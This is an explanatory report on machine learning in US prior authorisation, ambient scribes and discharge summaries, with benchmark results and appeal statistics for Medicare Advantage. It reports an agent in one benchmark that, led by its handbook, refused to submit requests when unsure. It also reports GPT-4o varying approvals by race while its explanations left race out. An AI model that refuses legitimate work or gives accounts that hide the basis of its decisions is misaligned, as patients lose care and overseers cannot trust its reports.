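# Automating prior authorisation, clinical dictation and medical summaries with machine learning

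## What work is being automated, and what was it meant to fix?

Doctors, hospitals and health insurers use machine learning for three kinds of paperwork. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Insurers use it in prior authorisation, where they pay for a treatment only if they approved it before the patient received it. Clinicians use it to turn speech into the clinical note, the written record of a visit. Both use it to summarise a patient's existing record. Many newer systems contain a large language model, which learns from text and writes by predicting the next piece of text.

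This paperwork affects treatment. An insurer's refusal can stop a scan, and a mistake in a note can mislead every clinician who reads it later. Most of the evidence on prior authorisation comes from the United States, where insurers use it most. Research on notes and summaries also comes from Britain and the Netherlands.

### One patient's paperwork

Joan Pruitt, a fictional 70-year-old patient, sees her family doctor about back pain that has lasted three months and now runs down her left leg. During the visit, she mentions that eight weeks of physiotherapy did not help. The doctor examines her and decides to order an MRI scan of her lower spine.

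The doctor then has to write the note. She can type it or use dictation software, which transcribes what she deliberately says to it. Engineers judge such software by its word error rate, which is the number of wrongly substituted, dropped and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, records the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor should read and correct before she signs it. According to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), says scribes differ from older voice-to-text tools because they have to pick out what belongs in a note from a sprawling conversation.

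Selection can fail in two ways. A hallucination is content that nothing in the source supports, such as a normal result for a reflex test the doctor never did. An omission is relevant content that the draft leaves out. Suppose Joan's draft leaves out the physiotherapy and the doctor signs it anyway at the end of a long clinic. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

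The note is also the basis of the bill. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, explains that medical coders read the note and assign standard codes for the diagnosis and the service, which go to the insurer in a claim. Software that suggests codes is already in wide use, and newer tools can assign them without a human coder. For a return visit like Joan's, the code is one of five, 99211 to 99215, and a higher number generally brings more money. Coding intensity is the extent to which providers bill visits and stays under codes for more complex, better-paid care. An insurer that thinks a code is too high may respond by downcoding, or paying the claim at a lower-paid code than the one billed.

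Before the scan, the clinic's staff send Joan's insurer a request with the note attached. A reviewer, a program or both check the request against the insurer's written criteria for medical necessity, the requirement that a treatment be appropriate for the patient to be covered. For a spinal MRI, insurers commonly require about six weeks of physiotherapy or similar treatment first, unless there are warning signs of a more serious condition. Joan has completed this treatment, but her note does not show it, so the insurer refuses the request. An insurer's denial rate is the share of requests it refuses in full or in part.

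Her doctor appeals with the physiotherapist's records, and the insurer reverses its decision. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. Few denials are appealed, so this rate doesn't measure the share of all denials that were wrong.

The scan shows a disc pressing on a nerve, and Joan goes into hospital for an operation, which needs its own authorisation. When she leaves, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary to tell the next clinician what happened during her stay and what must follow, such as a new painkiller and the date to restart her blood thinner. To write it, the doctor has to read days of notes, results and drug charts. Hospitals would like a language model to read these records and write a first draft.

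### Who pays whom

How much of this Joan would encounter depends on who insures her. Traditional Medicare is US government insurance for people who are disabled or at least 65, and it pays doctors and hospitals directly. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans a set monthly sum for each Medicare patient they cover, with more for sicker patients, and the plans pay providers out of that money. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs traditional Medicare and regulates Medicare Advantage. Medicaid covers people on low incomes. The federal government and the states share its cost, and most states hire private plans to run much of it. Marketplace plans are policies that individuals buy on public exchanges, often with a subsidy. Most other working-age Americans have cover through an employer, which either buys a policy or pays the claims itself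 and hires an insurer to administer them.

Under these arrangements, a doctor who earns a fee for each service gains by doing more, while a plan with a fixed income gains by paying for less. Prior authorisation is used most where plans have a fixed income. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, found that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, most often costly ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare requires it only for a short list that includes some outpatient procedures, non-emergency ambulance trips and medical equipment. Joan's doctor would not need permission for the MRI under traditional Medicare. In 2024 Medicare Advantage plans handled about 170 requests per 100 members, compared with 2 per 100 people in traditional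 Medicare.

In Britain, taxes fund the National Health Service (NHS), so a family doctor who wants a scan refers the patient without asking an insurer to pay. The NHS restrains spending mainly through budgets, waiting lists and national decisions about which drugs and procedures to fund. Some of its procedures resemble prior authorisation, such as the forms that hospital doctors complete before prescribing certain expensive drugs, but they operate on a much smaller scale than in America. NHS doctors do still have to write notes, along with other administrative work. *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*, a national observational study, found that resident doctors, who are qualified but still in training posts, spend four hours on administration for every hour with patients. Those who used electronic records spent 44% of their observed time on work that involved no patient and did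 not need a doctor, compared with 37% for those on paper. The NHS therefore has good reason to buy software that writes notes and summaries, but little need for software that reviews payment requests.

### The burden

The American Medical Association's *AMA survey* of 1,000 practising doctors found that practices complete an average of 40 prior authorisations per physician per week, which take 13 hours of physician and staff time. Two in five of the doctors employ staff who work only on prior authorisations. The association ran the survey in December 2025, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026). In Medicare Advantage alone, insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation determinations in 2024, up from 49.8 million in 2023, mostly because the plans had more members, according to KFF.

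Notes take more of the doctor's own time. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found that US clinic doctors spend an average of 5.8 hours actively working in the electronic record for every 8 hours of scheduled patients. They spend 2.3 of those hours on documentation and another 1.1 reading charts. They do about two-fifths of the record work outside clinic hours. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers timed visits at primary care clinics for US military veterans and found that the record took up 35% of an in-person visit, which lasted 24 minutes on average.

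Prior authorisation and note-writing burden different people. In a survey with nearly 18,000 responses, doctors reported working 57.8 hours a week in 2024, including 7.3 hours of administration such as prior authorisation, insurance forms and meetings (Berg, 2025, *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*). If the figure of 13 hours per physician is anywhere near right, clinic staff must be doing much of the authorisation work. Automating it would mainly save a practice wages, whereas automating notes would give doctors back part of their evenings.

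### What the early proposals promised

The first plans to automate prior authorisation aimed to replace telephone calls and faxes with standard electronic forms, and had little to do with AI. HIT Consultant (2017) reported an industry estimate that a fully electronic request would take a provider 6 minutes instead of 20 and cost $1.89 instead of $7.50. CAQH (2020), the non-profit behind that estimate, later estimated that making all the administrative transactions it tracked fully electronic could save $13.3 billion a year, a third of what the industry spent on them.

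Progress has been slow. In the CAQH (2025) index, 40% of medical prior authorisations were fully electronic, up from 31% two years earlier. Doctors told the American Medical Association that the telephone is still the most common route for medical services, and only 24% of them have electronic authorisation for drugs in their record system (Henry, *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers' prior authorization promises*). Forty requests in 13 hours comes to just under 20 minutes each, the same as the 2017 estimate for the manual process. The two figures come from different methods, but they don't suggest that requests have become much faster.

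Automated note-writing was proposed to address an existing complaint, the time doctors spent on records. AONL (2017), an organisation of nurse leaders, summarised a study of 142 family doctors in Wisconsin who spent nearly six hours of an 11.4-hour day on the electronic record. Around the same time, medical informatics researchers began to write about a "digital scribe" that would listen to the visit and write it up while the doctor looked at the patient. They expected it to develop in stages, from better dictation to drafts for a clinician to correct, and eventually to notes that needed a human only for exceptions. Reviews of speech recognition focused more narrowly on quicker and cheaper typing, and warned about errors. Supporters of automatic summaries argued that records had grown too long for anyone to read before a ten-minute appointment.

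The American Medical Association's *Physicians' greatest use for AI?* reports that 80% of doctors surveyed considered AI relevant to their practice for billing codes, charts and visit notes, 71% for prior authorisation and 69% for chart summaries. Evidence that the products worked came more slowly. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a rapid review from October 2025, had only six studies to draw on, four of which dealt with documentation time.

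The case for real-time prior authorisation rests on the fact that insurers eventually approve most requests. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than nine in ten in full in 2024. A program that compares the record with the criteria could approve the clear cases in seconds and leave the difficult ones to people. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) adds two uses on the clinic's side, assembling a complete request, which might have caught the missing physiotherapy in Joan's case, and drafting the appeal. The paper also warns that if reviews become cheaper, insurers can afford to conduct more of them, which may expand a flawed process.

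In June 2025 about 60 insurers pledged to reduce and speed up prior authorisation, and to issue most electronic approvals in real time by 2027. A year later their trade association, AHIP, said that plans had eliminated 6.5 million authorisations, or 11%. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) found in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that some insurers no longer intended to carry out every part of the pledge, and that patients and clinicians had noticed little improvement.

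### The dispute over prior authorisation itself

Insurers say that prior authorisation prevents waste, fraud and unsafe care, and Joan's case shows why that is plausible. Most back pain improves without a scan, and scans of healthy people often show worn discs that cause no symptoms but can lead to needless surgery. There is also some evidence that prior authorisation saves money. In 2014, CMS began requiring it for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips in certain states. This saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF, and CMS extended it nationwide after it met the programme's requirements on access, quality and cost. However, savings on transport are weak evidence about scans or chemotherapy. Insurers also say that prior authorisation is less common than its reputation suggests. AHIP says it applies to fewer than 7% of commercial medical claims, a figure that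 appears in Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*, a broker's newsletter.

Clinicians respond that prior authorisation also holds up needed care. In the December 2025 survey, 95% of doctors said that it delays necessary care, and 79% said that patients at least sometimes abandon treatment because of it. Another question found that 26% had seen it lead to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, such as a hospital admission, permanent impairment or death. This last figure is the share of doctors who recall at least one case, not the rate of harm among patients. The association that collected these figures campaigns against prior authorisation. Most of the doctors (88%) also believe that prior authorisation increases the overall use of care, for instance through extra visits and cheaper treatments that fail first.

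Whether prior authorisation prevents waste or shifts a burden onto patients depends largely on whether the care they never receive was needed. Neither total savings nor surveys of frustrated doctors can establish that. Faster software can't either, but it can shorten the wait, which is a harm even when the request is approved. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had 7 days to answer a standard request, down from 14.

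### How far adoption has gone

The fullest count of AI use in prior authorisation comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, which surveyed 93 large insurers between October 2024 and January 2025. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. Only 9 were using, planning or exploring it to review requests for denial, and 4 had it in production. The insurers described their own practices, and several said they use AI to pick out or summarise clinical information for a human reviewer, which can influence a denial without counting as an automated one.

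AJMC's *Artificial Intelligence Grows Across Health Care, Led by Administrative Processes* (2026) reports newer CAQH data, in which nearly 60% of medical plans used AI for some purpose in 2025 and more than two-thirds used it for prior authorisation. The second figure probably covers only plans that use AI at all. If so, about 40% of all plans use it for prior authorisation, which is close to the 29 in 76 that told the regulators they had it in production. The same calculation for providers gives roughly one in eight.

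Estimates of AI scribe use vary widely, partly because some count doctors and others count institutions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of doctors said in January and February that they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Figures for institutions are much higher. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a market-research survey of 120 US health systems in which 68% had AI note-taking. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using records software from Epic, the largest US supplier, had adopted a scribe or were installing one by June 2025. It counts every hospital in a system as an adopter once the system has begun adopting a scribe, however few of its doctors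 use it. At UCSF, an enthusiastic early user, 70% of physicians now work with one.

Doctors' use of AI for summaries has grown fastest, from the lowest starting point. The share who use it to summarise charts rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in early 2026, and the share who use it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes rose from 20% to 30%. Doctors weren't asked about hospital discharge summaries separately. All of these figures are probably too low by now, because a survey reported in November found that doctors' use of AI had surged during the year (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

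## How does software decide a prior authorisation request?

An insurer's software takes in the request, finds the relevant facts in the attached records, compares them with the insurer's criteria and makes a recommendation. It then approves the request or passes it to a human reviewer. An early mistake affects every later step, so if the program misses the letter from Joan's physiotherapist, it can make the wrong recommendation even if it interprets the criteria perfectly.

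### Getting the request to the insurer

Joan's clinic can fax the request, type it into the insurer's website or send it directly from its record system. A fax reaches the insurer as an image, which software must turn into text before another program can search it. Some states use AI for this in Medicaid, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme. A web form gives the insurer tidier data, but staff must copy the facts in by hand and may leave out anything the form has no field for.

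A direct connection needs an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which two programs exchange data. A federal rule from January 2024, CMS-0057-F, requires the insurers it covers to offer one for prior authorisation from 1 January 2027. The API must list the services covered, identify the documents needed for approval, and carry both the request and the answer (CMS, 2024). The answer must be an approval with an end date or condition, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. Joan's doctor could then see in the record system, while ordering the scan, that the insurer wanted evidence of physiotherapy.

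Other parts of the rule took effect in January 2026. Insurers must now answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, and must give a specific reason for each denial, even one sent by fax. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, and marketplace plans on the federal exchange, though the marketplace plans are exempt from the deadlines. According to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, the rule excludes employer plans, plans on state-run exchanges and traditional Medicare, which has its own pilot of AI-assisted review. The deadlines therefore do not cover most working-age Americans.

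The rule also excludes drugs. In April 2026 CMS proposed extending many of the rule's requirements to them (CMS, 2026), and its briefing slides give 1 October 2027 as the proposed date for adding drugs to the API. CMS's page on the original rule, last updated on 31 August 2026, still lists January 2027 as the main API deadline.

The API transmits a request but does not determine whether it is approved. An insurer can comply with the rule and still have a nurse read every file, and an insurer that receives requests by fax can still use a language model to process them.

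### From the record to a recommendation

Once the request arrives, software looks for the facts that the criteria mention. Some, such as the diagnosis and the patient's age, are in coded fields, while others appear only in the doctor's written notes. For Joan, a program might extract three months of back pain, pain down the left leg and no warning signs, but find nothing about physiotherapy. She may still have had physiotherapy that the notes don't mention, so a program that treats missing information as a "no" could wrongly record that she hadn't.

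The next step is matching. A simplified criterion for Joan's scan might read:

(pain for at least six weeks AND six weeks of physiotherapy or similar treatment) OR a warning sign of serious disease

Joan meets the first condition and has no warning sign. It is unknown whether she meets the second, so the whole expression is neither true nor false. The right response is to ask the clinic for the physiotherapy records, but software that allows only "yes" and "no" has to mark the condition as met or unmet without them.

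The program then produces a score or a recommendation, and the insurer's settings determine what happens next. States and insurers that use automation for decisions told MACPAC that their tools either approve a request or refer it to a clinician. One state made an exception for administrative rejections. Its system automatically rejects incomplete requests, tells the provider why and invites a new submission. Joan's request might be rejected this way before anyone has judged her medical need, and she would still have to wait.

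All the states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed used some automation, most often fixed rules, but only some let it make decisions. They used automation more for scans, medical equipment, dental care and drugs than for other services. Software vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Fixed rules are if-then statements that people write. Cigna's PxDx works roughly this way, comparing the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim. Rules give the same answer for the same data, and an auditor can read them. But they can't interpret text that nobody has converted into codes, and a single programming mistake in a rule affects every patient the rule applies to. A patients' advocate told MACPAC that a programming error in one state's algorithm led to large numbers of people being denied care.

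Developers train a classifier on thousands of old requests and the decision made on each. The classifier adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. It then gives each new request a score, such as a 70% chance of approval. The insurer picks a cut-off, perhaps 90%, and the software approves everything above it. Raising the cut-off sends more valid requests to reviewers but lets fewer invalid ones through. UnitedHealth's nH Predict also learned from earlier patients, but it estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

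The main danger with a classifier is that it copies old mistakes. If reviewers used to refuse scans whenever a small clinic sent a brief note, the classifier learns to score such requests low. A test against past decisions won't reveal the problem, because it counts those wrongful denials as correct. Mello and colleagues warn that such tools can entrench an insurer's errors in this way, and that training data may lag behind changes in coverage policy. A state official also told MACPAC that Medicaid patients may have thinner electronic records than other people, which leaves developers with less suitable data.

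A large language model takes the record and the criteria as text and writes an answer with reasons. It can recognise that "eight weeks with the physio, no better" satisfies a rule about failed treatment, even though the wording differs. It can also misread the rule, apply it wrongly to the facts, or rely on a fact that isn't in the record. A product can combine methods, for instance by using a language model to extract the facts and fixed rules to make the decision. An auditor can then check the rules, but an error in extraction can still lead to a wrong decision.

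### How language models do in tests

The clearest evidence on which way the software errs comes from South Korea, where a single national insurer applies detailed criteria to cancer drugs. The insurer checks claims after treatment instead of before, but the task of matching cases to criteria is much the same. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) invented three cases for each of 74 drug regimens for three gynaecological cancers. One case met every condition, one clearly broke a condition, and one lacked a fact needed for the decision. Six models used the official guideline to sort the 222 cases.

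Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones. They did much worse on the 74 cases with missing information.

| Model | Called eligible | Called ineligible | Correctly called undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 1 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 0 | 41 |
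| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 1 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 4 | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 31 | 2 | 41 |

Across all six models, 188 of the 235 errors were approvals of cases with a missing fact. Telling the models to check each condition in turn made no significant difference. A model that behaved this way with Joan's request would assume she had had the physiotherapy and approve the scan. That decision would be correct for Joan, but for another patient the same assumption would lead the model to approve a scan that the insurer's criteria exclude. These mistakes cost the insurer money and rarely deny anyone care, at least when the decision comes before treatment. The accuracy figures don't carry over directly to an insurer's workload, because a third of the test cases lacked a vital fact by design and the models received tidy lists of facts instead of long, messy records.

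Software can also err by refusing treatment. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to act as an insurer's medical reviewer. It had to choose between two ways to rebuild the tongue after cancer surgery, a simple skin graft or a costlier flap of tissue from the forearm. The patients had identical cancers, and the prompt left out the details a surgeon would use to choose. Over 19,900 runs, the model's choices varied with the patient's demographics. Among 30-year-old men, it approved the flap for 60% of white patients, 73% of Asian patients and 30% of Black patients. Its explanations for these decisions sometimes mentioned age but left out race.

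The direction of this bias was inconsistent. When the prompt gave race and social status together, the model approved the flap for 57% of high-status Black patients and 24% of high-status white patients. This suggests that irrelevant details sway the model when it has little other information. Adding the extent of the tumour and a statement that the flap would work better raised approval to at least 98% in every racial group. Even with that statement, which nearly gives away the answer, the model approved the flap for only 60% of patients with a history of illicit drug use.

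Both tests require a single judgement. Real reviews involve looking up policies, opening records, passing the case between staff and writing a letter. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates this work with 20 healthcare programs and a handbook of 1,290 documents. It tests AI agents, which are language models that can operate software over many steps. Its 75 tasks are split equally between submitting requests for a clinic, reviewing requests for an insurer and supporting patients with long-term needs. An agent passes a task only if it gets every required element right.

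The best agent completed 28% of all tasks on a single attempt. The top score was 29% for clinic submissions and 41% for insurer reviews. In nearly a quarter of failures, the agent never took a required final action, so a failed task does not necessarily mean a wrong decision. The most common type of failure was poor clinical reasoning (35%), typically when an agent had the right evidence but misapplied the criterion. In another 13%, it misread the rule. Hallucination accounted for under 1%. These categories describe causes, so they don't show how many mistakes favoured approval. There is no full human score for comparison.

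Results on the clinic's side have since improved a great deal. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks with added procedural guidance. The agent completed 18 of 25 clinic submissions (72%) but only 9 of 25 insurer reviews (36%). With so few tasks, the difference between 36% and the earlier 41% could easily be chance. The difference between 72% and 36% is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that agents have become better at requesting approval than at judging requests. Similar guidance lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on insurer reviews by a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

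### Tools that write requests and appeals

Clinics use language models to draft requests, gather documents and contest denials. MACPAC cites a case report from orthopaedic surgery in which ChatGPT cut the time to write a request letter from one or two hours to ten minutes. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) describes a larger test, in which three models wrote letters for 45 invented patients in five specialties. The researchers scored each letter out of 12 for qualities such as accuracy, the medical argument and the account of earlier treatments. Average scores ranged from 11.7 to 12.0, and the researchers detected no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters.

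The letters often lacked details an insurer needs to process a request, such as the billing code or how long the approval should last. A record system could add many of these automatically. A more serious limitation of the test is that every prompt contained the patient's full treatment history. The test therefore shows that models can present a complete case well, but not whether they would notice that physiotherapy is missing from Joan's note.

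*Hard to Halt* tested agents that filled in an insurer's web form for genetic sequencing. Some of the 836 synthetic patient records had deficiencies, such as a missing document, that should have stopped the submission. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95% and 94% of the form-filling tasks, but almost never held back a deficient request. Gemini 3 Flash completed only 56% of the tasks and held back 17% of the deficient requests. Yet when researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro only to examine the deficient records, it identified 91% of the problems.

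Agents can also err by not submitting a request. In one configuration that Chen and colleagues tested, part of the handbook led the agent to keep checking and then refuse to submit when it was unsure. Both errors hurt patients, because insurers are more likely to deny an incomplete request and can't approve one they never receive. A clinic could reduce the number of incomplete requests by running the check as a separate step and having a member of staff decide whether to send the form.

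Software can draft appeal letters and identify the denials that an insurer is most likely to reverse. Mello and colleagues see a risk in basing these predictions on the insurer's past behaviour. If an insurer has always rejected a certain kind of appeal, the tool will advise clinics against filing it, and the insurer will have less reason to change. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of legal, policy and medical texts for training and testing such tools, suggests it would be better to predict whether an appeal deserves to succeed under the law or the policy. That would require experts to label cases on their merits, which takes far more work than copying the recorded outcomes.

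If both sides automate, one agent may end up negotiating with another. Chen and colleagues tried this on 23 requests, using the same model for the clinic and the insurer. The clinic's agent completed 30% of the requests when it worked alone. When an insurer's agent also had to respond and both sides had to pass every check, they completed none. In most cases the insurer's side never finished the medical director's decision. Five cases required a conversation between the clinic's doctor and the insurer's, but neither agent asked for one.

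### Testing the assurance that "AI only approves"

When people worry about automated denials, insurers usually answer that their software can approve a request but never refuse one. Several states now ban denial by AI alone.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 900 of them meet the criteria. Software approves 80% of the valid requests and 10% of the invalid ones. Reviewers handle the remaining 270. They correctly refuse all 90 invalid requests, but they also refuse half of the 180 valid ones because they distrust anything the software declined to approve.

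| | Meets the criteria | Does not meet them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Software approves | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| Reviewers receive | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Reviewers refuse | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The insurer wrongly denies 90 patients. The assurance that the software denies nobody is true, but it does not cover the software's effect on the reviewers. Some extra suspicion of referred requests is reasonable, since a third of them fail the criteria, compared with a tenth of all requests. But the other two-thirds are valid, so a reviewer who treats referral as evidence against the patient will refuse many people who qualify.

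Whether the software made things worse in this example depends on what reviewers would have done with all 1,000 requests. Automation has doubled the number of wrongful denials if reviewers would have refused 45 of the 900 valid requests (5%), but halved it if they would have refused 180 (20%). According to MACPAC, no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, with and without automation. An insurer could do so by sending a random share of requests straight to reviewers, then having independent doctors check the denials in both groups.

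Insurers reply that faster approvals free reviewers for hard cases, and the arithmetic partly supports this. In the example, 720 patients with valid requests get an answer almost at once. If reviewers previously spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 requests, the same staff could now spend 37 minutes on each of the remaining 270, enough time to phone Joan's clinic and ask about physiotherapy. If the extra care cut wrongful refusals from half of the 180 valid requests to a tenth, 18 patients would be wrongly denied instead of 90.

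This benefit depends on the insurer keeping its reviewers. If it cuts their hours by 73%, each difficult request gets the same ten minutes as before. MACPAC found that people involved in Medicaid expect automation to spread partly because states want to spend less on administration, so some cuts are likely. Extra time may also help little if the reviewer relies on an AI summary that omits the crucial fact. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or denial recommendation, even if this saves less time.

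## How often are denials wrong, and can automation be blamed?

Nobody counts wrong denials nationally. Regulators know roughly how many requests insurers refuse and how many appeals succeed, but judging whether a refusal was wrong requires checking the patient's condition against the coverage rules. In Medicare Advantage, the basic standard is that a plan must cover whatever traditional Medicare would. The most detailed recent figures concern post-hospital care, which is expensive and often refused by insurers.

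### Nursing admissions in June 2024

When a patient with a Medicare Advantage plan is too weak to go home after an operation, the hospital may ask the plan to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined such requests at 19 insurers. In June 2024 the insurers denied 12% of them. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of the appeals.

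The 19 insurers covered 86% of Medicare Advantage members. *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports about 109,400 requests, 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them. That raised the overall reversal rate, but the other 18 insurers together still reversed about 91% of their appealed denials. Denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%, though both extremes came from insurers with fewer than 600 requests. Among the largest insurers, Humana denied 13.5% of requests and UnitedHealth 12.9%.

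Even a successful appeal delays care. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. The patient usually waits in a hospital bed. LeadingAge represents providers of care for older people and had asked the inspector general for the study.

Half of the nursing requests went to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth-owned contractor that also works for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests in-house and 9% for other contractors. If naviHealth had matched the in-house rate, it would have issued about 1,600 fewer denials that month. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

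The 97% can't support LeadingAge's inference that naviHealth's nH Predict algorithm gets decisions wrong. The figure covers only denials that patients appealed, and it compares companies rather than decisions made with and without an algorithm. It may also largely reflect how UnitedHealth handles appeals, because the insurer decides the appeal and UnitedHealth could account for as much as three-quarters of naviHealth's requests. UnitedHealth reverses almost every nursing denial that patients appeal.

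Insurers denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% of requests for everyone else, the widest gap in the study. Some insurers explained that residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others argued that some residents were too impaired to take part in daily therapy. Whether or not these reasons are sound, they are coverage policies that a human reviewer could apply as easily as a program.

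### Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion study published the same month, examined two more expensive kinds of care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, often for more than 25 days. Insurers denied 54% of requests for rehabilitation and 65% of requests for long-term hospitals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Appeals succeeded far less often than in nursing care, at 43% for rehabilitation and 36% for long-term hospitals.

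naviHealth again had higher denial rates than in-house reviewers or other contractors, at 68% for rehabilitation and 73% for long-term hospitals, as Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports. The results of appeals varied enormously. Humana reversed 14% of the rehabilitation denials that patients appealed, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan reversed 86%. CVS reversed more than 80% for rehabilitation but only 10% for long-term hospitals, so a low overturn rate in one kind of care is no guide to an insurer's record in another.

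### From appeals to wrong denials

For every 10,000 nursing requests, these figures imply 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Nobody appeals the other 984 denials. Assuming that all 205 reversed denials were wrong and the 11 that insurers upheld were right, between 205 and 1,189 denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. That is 17% to 99% of denials, or 2% to 12% of all requests.

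The same calculation works for the other two kinds of care. The request counts for these come from Dehoff (2026).

| | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in June 2024 | 109,400 | 19,400 | 3,200 |
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Share of denials that were wrong, lowest | 17% | 13% | 13% |
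| Share of denials that were wrong, highest | 99% | 82% | 77% |

Appeals of nursing denials succeed more than twice as often as the others. But the lowest estimates of how often denials are wrong are similar, because patients appeal a smaller share of nursing denials.

Where the true share of wrong denials falls within each range depends on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If a fifth of the 984 unappealed nursing denials were wrong, about a third of all nursing denials were wrong, and the share rises to 58% if half were. The appealed denials aren't a random sample, so their error rate can't be applied to the rest. A hospital is more likely to appeal when it has a strong file, which suggests that the unappealed denials were more often correct.

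But people also give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline have difficulty appealing. Their relatives may have to learn the process during a family crisis.

Even the 17% isn't a firm minimum, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was reasonable when it was made. Joan's MRI should have been approved, for example, but the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the reviewer had, because her file did not mention the physiotherapy. AHIP says that missing information is a frequent cause of reversals, and complains that the inspector general did not separate paperwork denials from medical ones. If half of the 205 nursing reversals were due to new documents, and those denials count as reasonable,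 the minimum falls to about 9%. An insurer may also reverse a reasonable denial because the patient's condition changed during the wait.

Missing paperwork is a less convincing explanation for the differences between insurers. Hospitals everywhere send incomplete files, so it isn't obvious why one insurer reverses 14% of its appealed rehabilitation denials and another 86%. This may be partly because some insurers ask for the missing records before they decide, while others deny first. Connole reports that Yaver suggests requiring insurers to record a reason for each reversal. That would distinguish reversals based on new evidence from those that correct a mistake in the original review.

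Insurers may also reverse denials for commercial reasons. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, this counts against the plan's star rating, which people use to choose a plan. KFF suggests that some insurers may therefore prefer to reverse a denial early. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a Humana staff training presentation that explicitly linked outside reversals to star ratings. Still, an insurer that expects an independent reviewer to overturn its denial presumably has doubts about that decision.

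### Checking the files

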